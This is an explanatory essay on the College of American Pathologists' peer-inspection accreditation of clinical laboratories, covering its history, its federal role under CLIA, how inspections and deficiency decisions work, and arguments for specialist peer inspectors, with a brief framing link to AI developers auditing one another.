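# The College of American Pathologists' peer-inspection model of laboratory accreditation, and what it suggests for AI developers auditing each other

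## What CAP accreditation is and how peer inspection began

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is a professional society of pathologists, the physicians who diagnose disease from tissue, blood and other specimens. It also accredits thousands of medical laboratories through peer inspection. Every two years, it sends most of them a team of volunteer pathologists and technologists from another laboratory to inspect them using detailed checklists. The US federal government accepts a CAP inspection in place of its own. AI developers have recently begun to test one another's models, so the sixty-year history of laboratories inspecting each other is now relevant outside medicine.

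A clinical laboratory tests a specimen from a patient (blood, urine, a swab, tissue from an operation) and reports a result, such as a potassium level, a blood group, the presence of a virus or a diagnosis of cancer. The physician who acts on the result usually can't tell whether it is right. A false negative can leave an infection untreated, and a mistaken blood group can kill a transfusion patient. *LAP at 50* (Ford, 2012), an anniversary article in CAP's own magazine, describes how Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore was found in 2004 to have given at least 460 patients HIV or hepatitis C results that may have been wrong. The laboratory held CAP accreditation at the time. CAP concluded that employees appeared to have altered the testing instrument's quality control reports, which hid the problem from both CAP's and the state's inspectors.

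### Who inspects laboratories in the United States

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require every laboratory that tests human specimens for health reasons to hold a federal certificate. An earlier act, passed in 1967, had covered only laboratories that took specimens across state lines. Without a certificate, a laboratory generally cannot collect payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, enforces CLIA.

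A laboratory can satisfy CMS by passing an inspection or showing proof of accreditation. A new laboratory works under a temporary registration until it has done one or the other, as CMS (2026) explains in a paper on its application form. For laboratories that choose inspection by CMS, the inspectors normally come from a state agency acting on its behalf and return every two years. Accredited laboratories are inspected by an accrediting organization, a private non-profit body whose inspections CMS has agreed to accept. *CLIA Program; Approval of the College of American Pathologists* (1995), a notice CMS published under its former name, the Health Care Financing Administration, gives the conditions for that agreement. The organization's requirements must be at least as strict as the federal ones "when taken as a whole", so they need not match line by line.

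Laboratories that choose accreditation also choose their accreditor. CMS's *Number of CLIA Certificate of Accreditation Laboratories by Accreditation Organization* (2023) lists 6,427 laboratories for CAP, about 43 per cent of the total. COLA, which began with laboratories in physicians' offices, had 6,144, and the Joint Commission, which mainly accredits hospitals, had 1,909. Four small organizations shared the remaining 400 or so. Competition has since increased a little. COLA (2026) announced in June that CMS had approved it for tissue matching, so it can now accredit in every CLIA specialty, as CAP can.

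Proficiency testing directly checks whether a laboratory's results are right, whereas inspection shows how the laboratory works. A provider sends the laboratory samples without disclosing their contents, then grades its results. For most substances, CLIA requires three rounds a year of five samples each, with a pass mark of 80 per cent, so a failing method can be detected between inspections.

### A programme to forestall regulation

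Pathologists founded CAP in December 1946, and its first bylaws gave the board the power to set standards for hospital laboratories and issue certificates. The board made little use of that power for fifteen years. *In Pursuit of Excellence*, CAP's official history of its first half-century (Wagner, Carson and colleagues, 1997), records that in 1955 the board abolished its committee on laboratory evaluation after deciding that such work was not CAP's job.

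The idea came back in November 1960, when CAP's assembly of members asked the board to study a voluntary national programme. A planning committee backed the study in May 1961, saying openly that the purpose was "to avoid compulsory statutes and regulations which are sooner or later bound to result". CAP's historians treat this as foresight, and it was, since Congress passed such laws in 1967 and 1988. The committee's reason also shows that CAP wanted from the beginning to keep government out as well as to improve laboratories.

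The board then appointed an ad hoc committee of five pathologists to draw up the plan, and approved it in February 1962. Participation would be voluntary. Accreditation would last three years, and laboratories would pay an annual fee, initially $100. A commission of a chair and ten regional commissioners would run the programme and write the standards. The planners considered accrediting a select group of laboratories without inspection, but decided to require inspection for all.

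CAP still had to decide who would inspect when nobody had yet passed an inspection. It began with the laboratories of the ten commissioners. Once those had passed, the commissioners could pick other pathologists as volunteer inspectors. By the autumn of 1963, 222 laboratories had applied and 55 had won approval. The first certificate, issued in January 1964, went to Medical Laboratory Associates of Birmingham, Alabama, whose director, Joseph Cunningham, was the commissioner for the Gulf region. It is hard to see how else a profession could have started inspecting itself, but it meant that from the first certificate, CAP was accrediting laboratories run by its own commissioners.

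The early inspectors had standards but no common form for applying them. Dennis Dorsey, another regional commissioner, wrote the first checklist to make inspectors' judgements more uniform, and CAP published it in 1965. Williams (2019), writing as CAP's president, repeats a story that Dorsey's draft ran to ten pages and that his fellow commissioners asked him to shorten it. By 2019 CAP had 21 checklists with about 3,000 requirements.

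Much of the rest of the programme relied on personal acquaintance. Gerald Hoeltge, who joined in 1977, told Ford that CAP found its inspectors by personal phone calls and that "friendships were the infrastructure of getting the job done". Another veteran, Jay Schamberg, remembered no formal training. He said a newcomer watched one inspection, did one, then taught one. But Wagner and colleagues describe regional seminars and an inspector's manual from 1969 onwards. CAP paid pathologists' expenses to attend the seminars and asked them in return to inspect a laboratory or two. Probably the training existed but many inspectors never took it.

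CAP's publications do not agree on all of these dates. CAP's *Historical Timeline* dates the ad hoc committee's report to 1961 and the board's approval of the programme to 1962. *In Further Pursuit of Excellence* (2021), CAP's sequel to the official history, dates the programme itself from 1961, as does the CAP podcast *CAP's Accreditation Program Hits a Milestone* (2026). Williams puts the first checklist "several years" after the first accreditation, while CAP's *Establishment of CAP Laboratory Accreditation* agrees with the older history on 1965. Most of the disagreement comes from whether the writer counts from the committee, the board's vote or the first certificate.

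### The decision to enforce federal law

The federal government began to rely on the programme early. Under the 1967 act, a laboratory that took specimens across state lines could offer CAP accreditation instead of a federal licence, and in 1969 federal officials judged CAP's standards equivalent to their own. In 1973 CAP shortened its inspection cycle from three years to two, after comparing laboratories it inspected every year with those it inspected every third year. In 1979 the Joint Commission (then called the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals) agreed to stop inspecting hospital laboratories that CAP had accredited. For laboratories that did only local work, CAP accreditation remained optional as far as federal licensing was concerned.

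CLIA brought practically every laboratory under federal inspection. CAP could either apply to become an approved accrediting organization or remain a purely professional programme and let the government inspect separately. Paul Bachner, who sat on the board at the time, told Ford that the question was very controversial and the decision very close. Opponents of applying feared that CAP would surrender its independence, because it would lose some of its freedom to set the criteria that pathologists thought essential to patient care and would have to enforce federal rules, some of which it disagreed with. Supporters thought the programme would wither without recognition, because whoever enforced the federal law would displace it.

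The board voted in June 1991 to apply, on condition that CAP would not have to alter its basic principles or make major changes to how the programme ran. The condition looks like a concession to the doubters, but the evidence for how deeply the board was split is thin and rests largely on Bachner's memory some twenty years later. The 2021 history also mentions "considerable internal deliberations", but Bachner was its senior editor, so it is hardly independent evidence.

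Both camps were partly right. Frank Rudy, who chaired CAP's accreditation commission in 2012, said that the programme could not have grown as it did without federal approval, since each US laboratory would have faced a second inspection by somebody else. That is plausible, because few hospitals would pay for an inspection that didn't replace another one. In the other camp's favour, the federal notice of approval lists many requirements that CAP added or rewrote to match CLIA. One limits a person screening cell samples, such as cervical smears, to 100 slides in 24 hours. CAP did keep many rules that were stricter than the government's. For instance, it applied its quality control requirements even to the simple tests that CLIA largely exempts.

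The approval took effect on 9 February 1995. The government's notice establishes this date, though CAP's timeline and its 1997 history both give 1994. From then on, a US laboratory with CAP accreditation counted as meeting CLIA and no longer faced routine inspection by the state. In exchange, CAP had to tell the government within 30 days if it denied, suspended or revoked a laboratory's accreditation, and within 10 days if it found a fault that put patients in immediate jeopardy. It also had to hand over its inspection schedules on request, so that government inspectors could make validation inspections, which are second visits to check the first team's work. If those visits found enough problems that CAP had missed, the government could put CAP on probation or withdraw its approval.

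CAP also changed some practices that suited a collegial visit better than an official inspection. It stopped telling a laboratory's director the specific reason for a visit when it was investigating a complaint, and it planned 60 training seminars a year for inspectors. In 1993, according to Wagner and colleagues, the board had already adopted a task force's recommendation to make supplying inspection teams, previously voluntary, a condition of accreditation.

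Visits now carried higher stakes for the laboratory, because a team of colleagues could start a process that ended with the loss of its federal certificate and Medicare payment. The outcome can also become public. According to CMS's *2025 laboratory registry*, the agency asks every accrediting organization each year for a list of the laboratories it has sanctioned. CAP has nevertheless continued to describe the visits as educational. When CMS renewed CAP's approval in 2015, the College of American Pathologists (2015) quoted its president praising the "peer-based, educational inspection process". An inspector who comes both to teach and to enforce may find that the two jobs conflict, especially when the fault is serious and a fellow professional is responsible for it.

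### The programme today, and three views of it

Federal recognition did not produce the programme's growth by itself. CAP had about 2,000 accredited laboratories by 1979 and about 4,000 by the time CLIA passed. The number rose to 5,000 in 1996 and more than 7,000 in 2011. In August 2026 it was just over 8,500 (College of American Pathologists, 2026). CAP's *Annual Report 2025* lists laboratories in 60 countries, with more than 750 of them outside the United States and Canada. Williams counted nearly 2,200 volunteer pathologists who served as on-site inspectors in 2018, when CAP inspected more than 4,300 laboratories. That count does not include the technologists and other staff on the inspection teams.

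The inspectors are unpaid, but CAP took in $66.8 million in accreditation fees in 2025, about 22 per cent of its operating revenue. Another $215.8 million came mostly from proficiency testing, which it sells to more than 23,000 laboratories. Any accredited US laboratory that is unhappy with how CAP treats it can switch to a rival accreditor. So when CAP describes the merits of its model, it does so as a seller as well as a professional body.

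The alternatives mostly use professional inspectors. State agencies send public employees, and COLA and the Joint Commission use paid surveyors. A professional inspector may see far more laboratories in a year than a volunteer does, and has no laboratory of their own for the inspected laboratory's staff to inspect later. The College of American Pathologists, on its page for prospective customers, calls its peer model unique and says that its inspectors understand a laboratory's difficulties "because they face them every day".

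The main argument for peer inspectors is that nobody else knows the work well enough to see where it is going wrong. Critics reply that peers are too close to the people they inspect. They belong to the same small profession, often work nearby, and have reasons to be lenient that a salaried outsider would not have. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the quality of laboratory inspections in a 2006 report. US practice has come closest to a middle position, which accepts peers as inspectors if somebody else checks their work. CAP's paid staff might review their findings, or government inspectors might revisit a sample of the same laboratories.

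## How a peer inspection runs, from checklist to decision

CAP writes the checklists, and one of its committees decides whether each laboratory keeps its accreditation. Between those two steps, the inspectors choose which records to open and whom to question, and decide whether to report what they find as a fault. CAP's *Laboratory Accreditation Manual* (2023) gives the fullest account of the procedure, though CAP has changed a few steps since.

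### The checklists

CAP has 21 checklists. According to its summary of the current edition, *CAP Accreditation Checklists* (2025), 18 of them each cover a branch of testing or a type of laboratory, such as microbiology, transfusion medicine or fertility work. The other three, All Common, Laboratory General and Director Assessment, apply more widely. All Common covers what every section of a laboratory does, such as maintaining instruments and taking part in proficiency testing, and inspectors use it alongside each section's own checklist. Laboratory General covers the laboratory as a whole, including its computers, staff and safety. Director Assessment covers the laboratory director, who is responsible for everything the laboratory does.

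The checklists contained about 3,000 requirements in 2019, according to Williams, and about 2,800 in 2023, according to that year's manual. Both numbers are rounded, so the drop may mean little. CAP usually revises the checklists once a year, with advice from its scientific committees, its inspectors and accredited laboratories, and CMS approves them annually. CAP released the 2025 edition that December, with updates for digital pathology and for specimens that patients collect themselves, according to its announcement, *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025). CAP can also change an edition already in use. On 3 November 2025, according to its *News and Updates for Laboratories*, it changed the 2024 edition with immediate effect because CMS had issued guidance that gave laboratories more flexibility.

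No laboratory has to meet all of these requirements. Each laboratory gives CAP an activity menu, which lists every test it reports and the methods it uses, and answers a general questionnaire. CAP then sends a customized checklist for each section, leaving out the requirements that don't apply. A laboratory that runs only the simplest tests gets a much shorter set. Since 2022, CAP has also trimmed the notes inside individual requirements for next-generation sequencing, which reads many DNA fragments at once, so that a cancer laboratory doesn't have to read technical detail meant for infectious disease.

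The test menu that the laboratory declares therefore determines most of what the inspectors will ask about, and CAP expects them to check it. They compare the menu with the procedure manuals and ask about newly introduced tests. If they find a test that isn't on the menu, they phone CAP and say whether anyone on the team knows enough to inspect it. CAP then decides whether the team may inspect the test and immediately sends any missing requirements.

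The laboratory and the inspection team receive the same customized checklists, and laboratory staff can download a master version that includes the instructions to inspectors. CAP also publishes the ten deficiencies that inspectors cited most often in the previous year, most recently in *2025 CAP Top 10 Most Common Checklist Deficiencies* (2026). Williams maintained that busy laboratories much prefer a prescriptive checklist that tells them exactly what to do and how to show they have done it. He is probably right, and seeing the checklist in advance should lead laboratories to fix many faults before the inspection. But it also lets them prepare paperwork for questions they know are coming, and much of CAP's advice to inspectors is about how to look beyond the paperwork.

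### The parts of a requirement

Every requirement has a number, a subject header, a phase and a declarative statement. COM.01500, the manual's example, is from the All Common checklist (COM) and covers alternative performance assessment. When CAP does not require proficiency testing for a test, the laboratory must check the test's accuracy another way at least twice a year. It might split a sample with another laboratory and compare the results, or compare its results with those from an established method of its own. CAP's least preferred option is reviewing patients' charts to see whether the results made clinical sense.

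The phase indicates how serious a breach would be. The declarative statement is the sentence or two that the laboratory must satisfy. Many requirements add a note, which is equally binding unless CAP has worded it as a recommendation or a best practice. Many also list evidence of compliance. For COM.01500, the evidence is a list of the tests that the laboratory has marked for alternative assessment "AND" the records of those assessments. CAP capitalizes the word to warn that one item alone may not be enough, since a list without records would not show that the laboratory had done the assessments.

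An older requirement shows how judgement enters even here. GEN.10000, a Phase II requirement in CAP's *Laboratory General Checklist* (2007), dates from when CAP phrased every requirement as a yes-or-no question. The question was whether the laboratory's written procedures for proficiency testing were "sufficient for the extent and complexity" of the tests it ran. Under the note, the procedures had to cover how staff handled the samples and investigated wrong answers. The laboratory "should" also have had a way to investigate results that passed but leaned consistently in one direction. An inspector can quickly confirm that such procedures exist, but has to know how complicated the testing is to judge whether they are sufficient.

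### Matching a team to a laboratory

Suppose a hospital laboratory has its accreditation anniversary on 1 October. It starts its reapplication about seven months earlier, and the inspectors will use the edition of the checklists current at that point, even if CAP publishes a newer one before they come. The visit must take place in the 90 days before the anniversary, so no earlier than 3 July. The team leader gives a US laboratory two weeks' notice of a routine visit, according to CAP's *Guide to CAP Accreditation* (2025).

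The inspectors come from another laboratory that has a duty to inspect. A laboratory director who signs CAP's terms of accreditation promises to supply a trained team at least once every two years if a regional or state commissioner asks for one. The team must be comparable in size and scope to the one needed to inspect the director's own laboratory, so a university hospital must supply a larger team than a small clinic. Since each laboratory also receives one routine visit every two years, the programme has about as many teams as it needs, provided that the commissioners ask nearly every laboratory for one.

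CAP can match the two laboratories up to 15 months before the anniversary. It checks the distance between them, their size and complexity, and any known conflicts of interest, and a state commissioner confirms the choice. CAP assigns only the team leader, who then assembles the rest of the team. The leader should be a peer of the laboratory director, with similar status, a similar type of practice and a hospital or laboratory of similar size. The leader is usually a board-certified pathologist, but in fields that pathologists don't normally direct, such as the study of chromosomes, a scientist of the same standing may lead instead. If the laboratory's director is a pathologist, CAP needs the director's agreement to send a leader from another profession.

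The leader may choose technologists (preferably with experience as supervisors), pathologists, doctoral scientists and pathologists in training. All must have completed CAP's inspector training, and some disciplines need an approved specialist. CAP recommends a number of inspector-days based on the laboratory's disciplines and test volumes. A leader who wants to bring more people has to ask first, or CAP may refuse to pay their expenses. One person often covers two areas, such as haematology and urinalysis, to keep the team small.

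A small hospital with a basic test menu can have a staff inspector instead of volunteers. A hospital network can ask for one team to inspect all its laboratories over several days. In that case, the same person should inspect a given discipline at every site, so that the laboratories aren't held to different readings of the same rule.

Before the visit, the leader receives a packet for each laboratory. It contains the checklists, the activity menu, a list of instruments, an organization chart, the director's curriculum vitae, any complaint report and a guide called "To Cite or Not to Cite". It also includes the previous inspection report, so that the team can check whether the laboratory corrected its earlier faults. Another document lists every analyte (a substance or property that a test measures) on which the laboratory scored below 100 per cent in any of the last six rounds of proficiency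 testing. Since a laboratory can usually get one sample in five wrong and still pass, this list includes errors that were too few to make it fail.

### Inspecting two years of work in a day

If the invented laboratory has 1,200 applicable Phase II requirements and receives ten inspectors for an eight-hour day, the team has 4,800 minutes, or four minutes per requirement, before allowing for the Phase I requirements, the interviews and the closing meetings. CAP still expects the team to inspect every applicable item and to cover two full years of records. The team can do that only by checking several requirements at once and sampling the records.

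CAP groups its checklist requirements using instructions under four headings, Read, Observe, Ask and Discover (ROAD). The 2007 checklist had only the first three. Under "Read", an inspector reads the log of errors and accidents rather than just confirming that the laboratory keeps one. Under "Observe", the inspector might follow a blood draw from the arrival of the doctor's order to the delivery of the specimen and compare it with the written procedure. CAP wants inspectors to spend more time in the laboratory, watching and questioning, than in a room with documents.

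"Ask" means asking open questions. The 2007 checklist has a good example about control samples, which staff test to check that a method gives the results the laboratory expects. CAP suggested asking staff what they would do if the spread of the control results doubled in one month, and then what they would do if they couldn't find the cause. An inspector could instead ask whether the laboratory documents what it does when control results fall outside their limits, but staff who had read the checklist would say yes. A technologist who only knows where the written procedure is kept will struggle to explain what to do when the cause can't be found.

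Under "Discover", the inspector examines one or two matters closely, typically by following a specimen from collection to the final report. The inspector checks whether the person drawing the blood identified the patient properly, how the laboratory logged the tube when it arrived, whether the report shows the right reference range, and, if the result was dangerous, whether anyone told the doctor. Following one specimen covers requirements from several checklists. It also lets the inspector see the handovers between people and departments, which are easy to miss when reading one section's manuals at a time. In another technique, which CAP calls "teach me", the inspector chooses an instrument or a test and has the staff explain it from the beginning.

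Inspectors have more discretion in choosing which records to review. CAP advises them to look at the tests with the highest and lowest volumes, common problem areas and the results that matter most to patients, and to draw records from the beginning, middle and end of the two-year period. In its 2007 checklist, CAP recommended choosing two or three analytes in each section and reviewing everything about them, including whether the instrument's print-outs matched the results sent to patients. If inspectors find something wrong, they widen the search.

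Inspectors choose which tests to examine using the list of imperfect proficiency testing scores, and they can also use the laboratory's own incident reports. If they picked three tests at random in a section that runs sixty, and only one test had bad records, they would have one chance in twenty of picking it. For each proficiency testing failure, inspectors are supposed to check that the laboratory investigated promptly and had treated the samples like patients' specimens. For example, they look for proficiency samples that were run twice when patients' samples are run once. If a fault appears in none of these records, an inspector will find it only by happening to open the right file.

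### The interviews

The team leader, or a member qualified to lead, completes the Director Assessment checklist. Part of the evidence comes from 15-to-20-minute interviews with the laboratory director, the hospital's chief executive or administrator, and a representative of its doctors. The leader wants to know whether the director runs the laboratory or only signs the paperwork. The administrator can say how much authority the hospital gives the director, and the doctors' representative can say whether results arrive on time and whether the pathologists are helpful. Their answers, and those of the technical staff, can confirm or contradict the director's account.

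The leader must not ask about the laboratory's finances or contracts. CAP does want the leader to thank the administrator for choosing CAP as the laboratory's accreditor, which is slightly awkward while the leader is gathering evidence about the laboratory. A salaried inspector from a rival accreditor might have to say something similar, but a state inspector seems less likely to.

### Deficiency or recommendation

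An inspector must cite a deficiency when the laboratory fails to meet the intent of a requirement, but the laboratory does not have to do things the way the inspector's own laboratory does. CAP tells inspectors not to overlook a deficiency because it seems minor. A deficiency still counts if staff correct it immediately. For example, if the director signs an unsigned procedure after the inspector finds it, the inspector records the deficiency and notes that the laboratory corrected it during the inspection.

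If the laboratory complies but could do better, the inspector may make a recommendation instead. The consequences differ a good deal:

| Finding | What it means | What the laboratory owes CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II deficiency | The fault may seriously affect quality, endanger people or breach regulation | A response, a plan of correction and documents showing that the laboratory now complies |
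| Phase I deficiency | The fault may compromise quality but does not endanger anybody | A written account of the correction, with documents only if CAP asks for them |
| Recommendation | The laboratory complies, but the inspector suggests an improvement | Nothing, unless CAP later asks for action or turns the recommendation into a deficiency |

CAP forbids inspectors to make a recommendation when they should cite a deficiency. One of its examples of a proper recommendation is to keep staff competency records in one place instead of spread across sections. But if a laboratory regularly fails to record temperatures at weekends and does nothing about it, the inspector must cite a deficiency.

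Many hard cases lie between these and involve partial compliance. Suppose an inspector finds two blanks in two years of daily readings for one refrigerator. CAP advises inspectors to consider whether the gap is likely to affect test accuracy, patient care or safety, whether staff knew about it, and whether they did anything about it. One competent inspector might cite it, another might recommend a reminder on the log, and a third might mention it to the supervisor without writing it down, and each could defend that choice.

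CAP says in its manual that its programmes rely on inspectors' judgement "more than any other attribute", and that judgement is also the hardest attribute to standardize. CAP therefore wants inspectors to state in each citation how many records they examined and how many failed, so that someone who was not there can assess the fault and the laboratory's proposed correction. If the inspector and the laboratory read a requirement differently, they can also phone CAP's technical specialists during the visit.

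When a fault is serious or appears in several sections, the inspectors must bring it to the team leader, who decides whether the laboratory director has failed in his or her own duties. If so, the leader cites the director under the Director Assessment checklist. This could happen if a quality system exists in only some sections, or if the laboratory mishandles proficiency testing samples. It is the most personal finding a team can make, and the leader makes it about a peer of similar standing.

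### The private meeting and the summation conference

Before presenting its findings, the team meets alone for 30 to 60 minutes. The leader checks that the inspectors have covered every section and treated similar findings alike, so that the same problem is not cited as a deficiency by one inspector and a recommendation by another. The team may add or drop deficiencies, but must tell the laboratory if it does. Each inspector signs a statement that they have evaluated all the relevant requirements, will keep the findings confidential and have no conflict of interest.

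The summation conference follows, usually at the end of the working day. The laboratory director and senior staff attend, along with the hospital administrator and a representative of the doctors. Each inspector presents the deficiencies in their section and mentions what the laboratory did well. The findings should not be a surprise, because the inspectors have been discussing them with supervisors all day. The leader also says roughly how many requirements the team used, since thirty deficiencies sound less alarming when there were well over a thousand requirements to check.

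CAP's suggested script for the leader says that "the primary objective is not to find deficiencies" but to help the laboratory check its own compliance. A team may leave its recommendations out of the conference if there are many deficiencies, and the leader need not mention deficiencies against the director that the two have already discussed privately. Both arrangements are considerate, but the second means that the administrator, who employs or pays the director, may not hear the most important finding from the inspectors themselves.

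The team records its findings in the Inspector's Summation Report. The laboratory keeps a copy of the deficiencies and recommendations, usually handwritten, and this is the official report. The leader also writes confidential comments, in a section called Part A, which go only to CAP and, two years later, to the leader of the next team. In them the leader gives an opinion of the laboratory's quality and its ability to stay compliant, and notes any disagreement with the staff. CAP calls these comments "pivotal in accreditation decisions", particularly when it denies accreditation. A laboratory could therefore lose accreditation partly because of an assessment that its director has not read. The comments are presumably kept confidential so that the leader will write more frankly about a colleague.

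### From the report to the decision

The leader sends the report to CAP within two business days, or within 24 hours if the team found something seriously wrong. After that, the inspectors' only remaining duty is to tell CAP about any deficiency they later realize they forgot to cite.

The laboratory has 30 calendar days from the inspection to respond. For a Phase II deficiency, it might send a revised procedure with evidence of the director's approval, control records, or proof of new staff training. CAP won't accept a blank log sheet, since it shows only that the laboratory intends to start keeping records. A laboratory that doesn't respond at all may lose its accreditation.

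The laboratory may instead challenge a deficiency, but it must do so in its first response and send documents showing that it complied at the time of the inspection. Records created or altered on or after the day of the inspection do not count. If the challenge succeeds, CAP removes the deficiency from the permanent record. CAP does not accept challenges after it makes the accreditation decision.

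A technical specialist on CAP's staff reads the laboratory's responses first and can ask for more documents, which the laboratory should supply within ten days. The file then goes to a reviewing commissioner, a volunteer who judges each response and rules on any challenges. The commissioner can turn a recommendation into a deficiency, or add a deficiency if the team leader's confidential comments describe a clear breach that the team did not cite. The commissioner then recommends an outcome to the Accreditation Committee, which makes the decision. Its members are also CAP volunteers, so the laboratory is still judged by its own profession, but not by the people who visited it.

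If the invented laboratory were inspected on 10 September, its responses would be due by 10 October, nine days after its anniversary. It would stay accredited in the meantime. In 2023 CAP told laboratories to expect a decision about 75 days after the inspection, but in its 2025 guide it told them to expect one within 50 days, which for this laboratory would be by 30 October.

The committee grants accreditation once the laboratory has responded acceptably to every deficiency and documented that it has corrected all the Phase II ones. A laboratory that has corrected 25 deficiencies can therefore receive the same certificate as one that had none. In this respect, the inspection is more like a list of repairs than an exam with a pass mark. Patients and doctors who see the certificate can't tell how many deficiencies the inspectors found, because CAP keeps the findings confidential except from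 bodies entitled to them, such as CMS.

Because the inspectors do not make the decision, a team with a grudge cannot close a laboratory down, and a commissioner who sees many reports can correct an odd reading of a rule. Afterwards CAP tells the team leader which deficiencies it removed and which recommendations it converted, so the team can learn from its mistakes. But everyone who reviews the inspection works from what the inspectors wrote. The laboratory has every reason to object to a deficiency it thinks unfair, whereas nobody has the same reason to object when the inspectors leave one out, and the specialist and the commissioner would have no way of knowing. The review is therefore better at catching harsh inspectors than lenient ones, unless a second set of inspectors visits the same laboratory.

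### The 2.5 per cent rule

CAP's staff and the reviewing commissioner immediately review a laboratory if inspectors cite it on more than 2.5 per cent of the Phase II requirements that apply to it, or cite a problem with its directorship.

For the invented laboratory, with 1,200 applicable Phase II requirements, the threshold is

1,200 × 0.025 = 30.

The number of Phase II deficiencies must exceed the threshold to trigger the review, so the laboratory stays in the ordinary queue with 30 but is reviewed with 31. The threshold is lower when fewer requirements apply. For a small laboratory with 200 applicable requirements, it would be five, so six deficiencies would trigger the review. Phase I deficiencies don't count towards the threshold.

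CAP reasons that a laboratory with so many faults may not correct them all in 30 days, so the immediate review lets the commissioner discuss with the laboratory's director and the state commissioner whether correction is possible. The review is not itself a penalty, but the commissioner can also recommend a second inspection of the problem areas, or go straight to recommending probation, suspension or denial of accreditation.

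The rule spares inspectors from having to declare a laboratory bad, but it is crude. It counts Phase II deficiencies without weighing them, so a laboratory with 31 gaps in its records meets the threshold while one with three dangerous practices does not. The count also depends on the judgements described above. If the inspectors found 31 Phase II deficiencies and downgraded two of them to recommendations, the total would fall to 29. The directorship criterion partly makes up for the lack of weighing, since a leader who thinks that three dangerous practices show a failure of direction can trigger the review with a single citation, but this relies heavily on one person's willingness to write it.

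### Probation, suspension and revocation

The Accreditation Committee can take several steps short of ending a laboratory's accreditation. On ordinary probation, the laboratory stays accredited and keeps testing. The committee uses this when there seems to be no substantial risk of harm but, for example, it needs more facts or wants to monitor the corrections. If the faults could seriously harm patients or staff, as when a laboratory mixes up specimens or its director doesn't really oversee it, the committee can impose probation with immediate jeopardy. The laboratory then has five business days to correct the faults, after which the committee reconsiders its status.

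The committee can also suspend one section of a laboratory, and that section may then do no accredited testing. It does so when deficiencies pose a substantial risk and it either needs time to evaluate them or believes the laboratory can correct them within a set period. Failing proficiency testing, or not enrolling in it, can also lead to suspension. CAP generally settles a suspension within 45 days. Either the section gets its accreditation back or the whole laboratory loses accreditation.

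CAP revokes accreditation, or denies it to a new applicant, when a laboratory fails to meet the standards and can't correct the problems in the time allowed. A laboratory that relies on CAP accreditation to satisfy its regulator must then stop testing in the affected sections. CAP notifies CMS and the other bodies that recognize its accreditation, as it does for probation. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal, but the decision stands during the appeal. The laboratory cannot reapply for six months.

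Repeated failure in proficiency testing can stop a test without an inspector's involvement. Under CLIA, CAP must order a laboratory to stop running a regulated test for six months if, within the last twelve rounds, it has three unsatisfactory scores in a row on that test, or two separate runs of two unsatisfactory scores out of three. To resume, the laboratory must find and correct the cause, show how it ensured that patients' results were accurate, and pass a new set of samples. The next inspection team must verify that the laboratory obeyed the order.

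Most laboratories that pass use the checklists again a year later, when they inspect themselves with CAP's materials and must correct whatever they find. In 2023 the director also had to send CAP a signed form confirming the self-inspection. CAP now requires the form only on request, according to an October episode of its news podcast, *lone star lab success and lab leadership*. The self-inspection is still compulsory, and the next visiting team checks the records to see that the laboratory did it and corrected the faults it found.

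## The case for inspectors who do the same work

CAP's procedure leaves much to the inspector's judgement, and its defenders argue that people who still do the work will judge it best. They make five claims: practising colleagues know current methods, laboratories believe them, both sides learn from the visit, volunteers can cover many specialties cheaply, and staff will tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell an official. Most of the evidence comes from CAP's own officers and volunteers, and most of the objections come from accreditors that compete with CAP for customers.

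### Current technical knowledge

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) has its strongest case for peer inspectors where testing is hardest. For five of its checklists, CAP requires a specialty inspector, someone it has approved in that discipline.

| Checklist | What the laboratory does | What a general inspector would struggle to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cytogenetics | Looks for missing, extra or rearranged chromosomes | Whether the chromosome images are detailed enough to support the diagnosis |
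| Flow cytometry | Passes cells through a laser to identify them, often to diagnose leukaemia | Whether staff drew sensible boundaries between groups of cells |
| Histocompatibility | Matches transplant donors with recipients | Whether the laboratory is right to ignore a weak antibody reaction |
| Clinical biochemical genetics | Diagnoses inherited disorders of metabolism | Whether a pattern across dozens of substances supports the diagnosis |
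| Molecular pathology | Tests DNA and RNA | Whether the laboratory has shown that a new test works |

Suppose a laboratory has introduced a sequencing test for mutations in tumours. According to its validation study, which it must run before using the test on patients, the test found all 40 of the mutations it should have found. A general inspector can confirm that the study exists, that it covers accuracy and repeatability, and that the director signed it before the laboratory released any patient's result.

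An inspector who runs such a test would ask what the 40 mutations were. Perhaps 38 were changes to a single letter of DNA and only two were insertions or deletions, which sequencing software often finds harder to detect. A test that missed one single-letter change in ten would find all 38 less than 2 per cent of the time (0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.018), so finding them all is good evidence that the test detects such changes reliably. But a test that missed three-quarters of insertions and deletions would still find both of those in the study about one time in sixteen (0.25² ≈ 0.06), so the perfect score is very weak evidence that it detects them reliably.

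The specialist would also ask how many times the test reads each stretch of DNA. Say the laboratory claims to detect a mutation present in 5 per cent of the DNA, and its software reports a mutation only if at least five reads show it. With 100 reads, the probability that five or more show the mutation is about 56 per cent, so the test would miss nearly half of such mutations by chance alone. With 500 reads it would miss almost none. A test that averages 500 reads may still have a few positions with only 100, and a specialist would look for those.

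An inspector needs experience of sequencing to ask these questions, but need not still be practising. A molecular scientist hired by an accreditor last year could ask all of them. Continuing practice matters more when a field changes quickly. Frank Rudy told Ford in 2012 that CAP was working out how its checklist should cover whole genome sequencing, which had needed little attention a few years earlier. By then, someone who left the laboratory in 2007 would have been badly out of date in sequencing, though probably not in urinalysis.

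Working in a laboratory isn't always enough to qualify an inspector either. In the same article, Paul Bachner, a former CAP president, said that some technology would go beyond the expertise of CAP's current inspectors, "and I include myself in that category". He thought an on-site inspection might not be the best way to assess molecular tests, and that CAP might review more documents beforehand at its headquarters. His doubts carry some weight because he otherwise defended the programme.

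CAP advertises that only it offers specialty inspectors for key complex disciplines, but the difference from its rivals may be smaller than that suggests. The Joint Commission says it matches its surveyors' expertise to a laboratory's needs "where appropriate", and its *Laboratory Accreditation* page offers pathologist surveyors on request. These commitments are still weaker than a rule requiring an approved specialist.

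No published trial seems to have compared what a generalist and a specialist find when they inspect the same molecular laboratory. Lockwood, Mahmoud and colleagues (2021) studied the deficiencies that CAP's inspectors cite most often in laboratories that test tumours for mutations. Such a study can help CAP improve its checklist, but it can't show what a generalist would have missed, because it counts only what specialists cited.

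### Being believed by the laboratory

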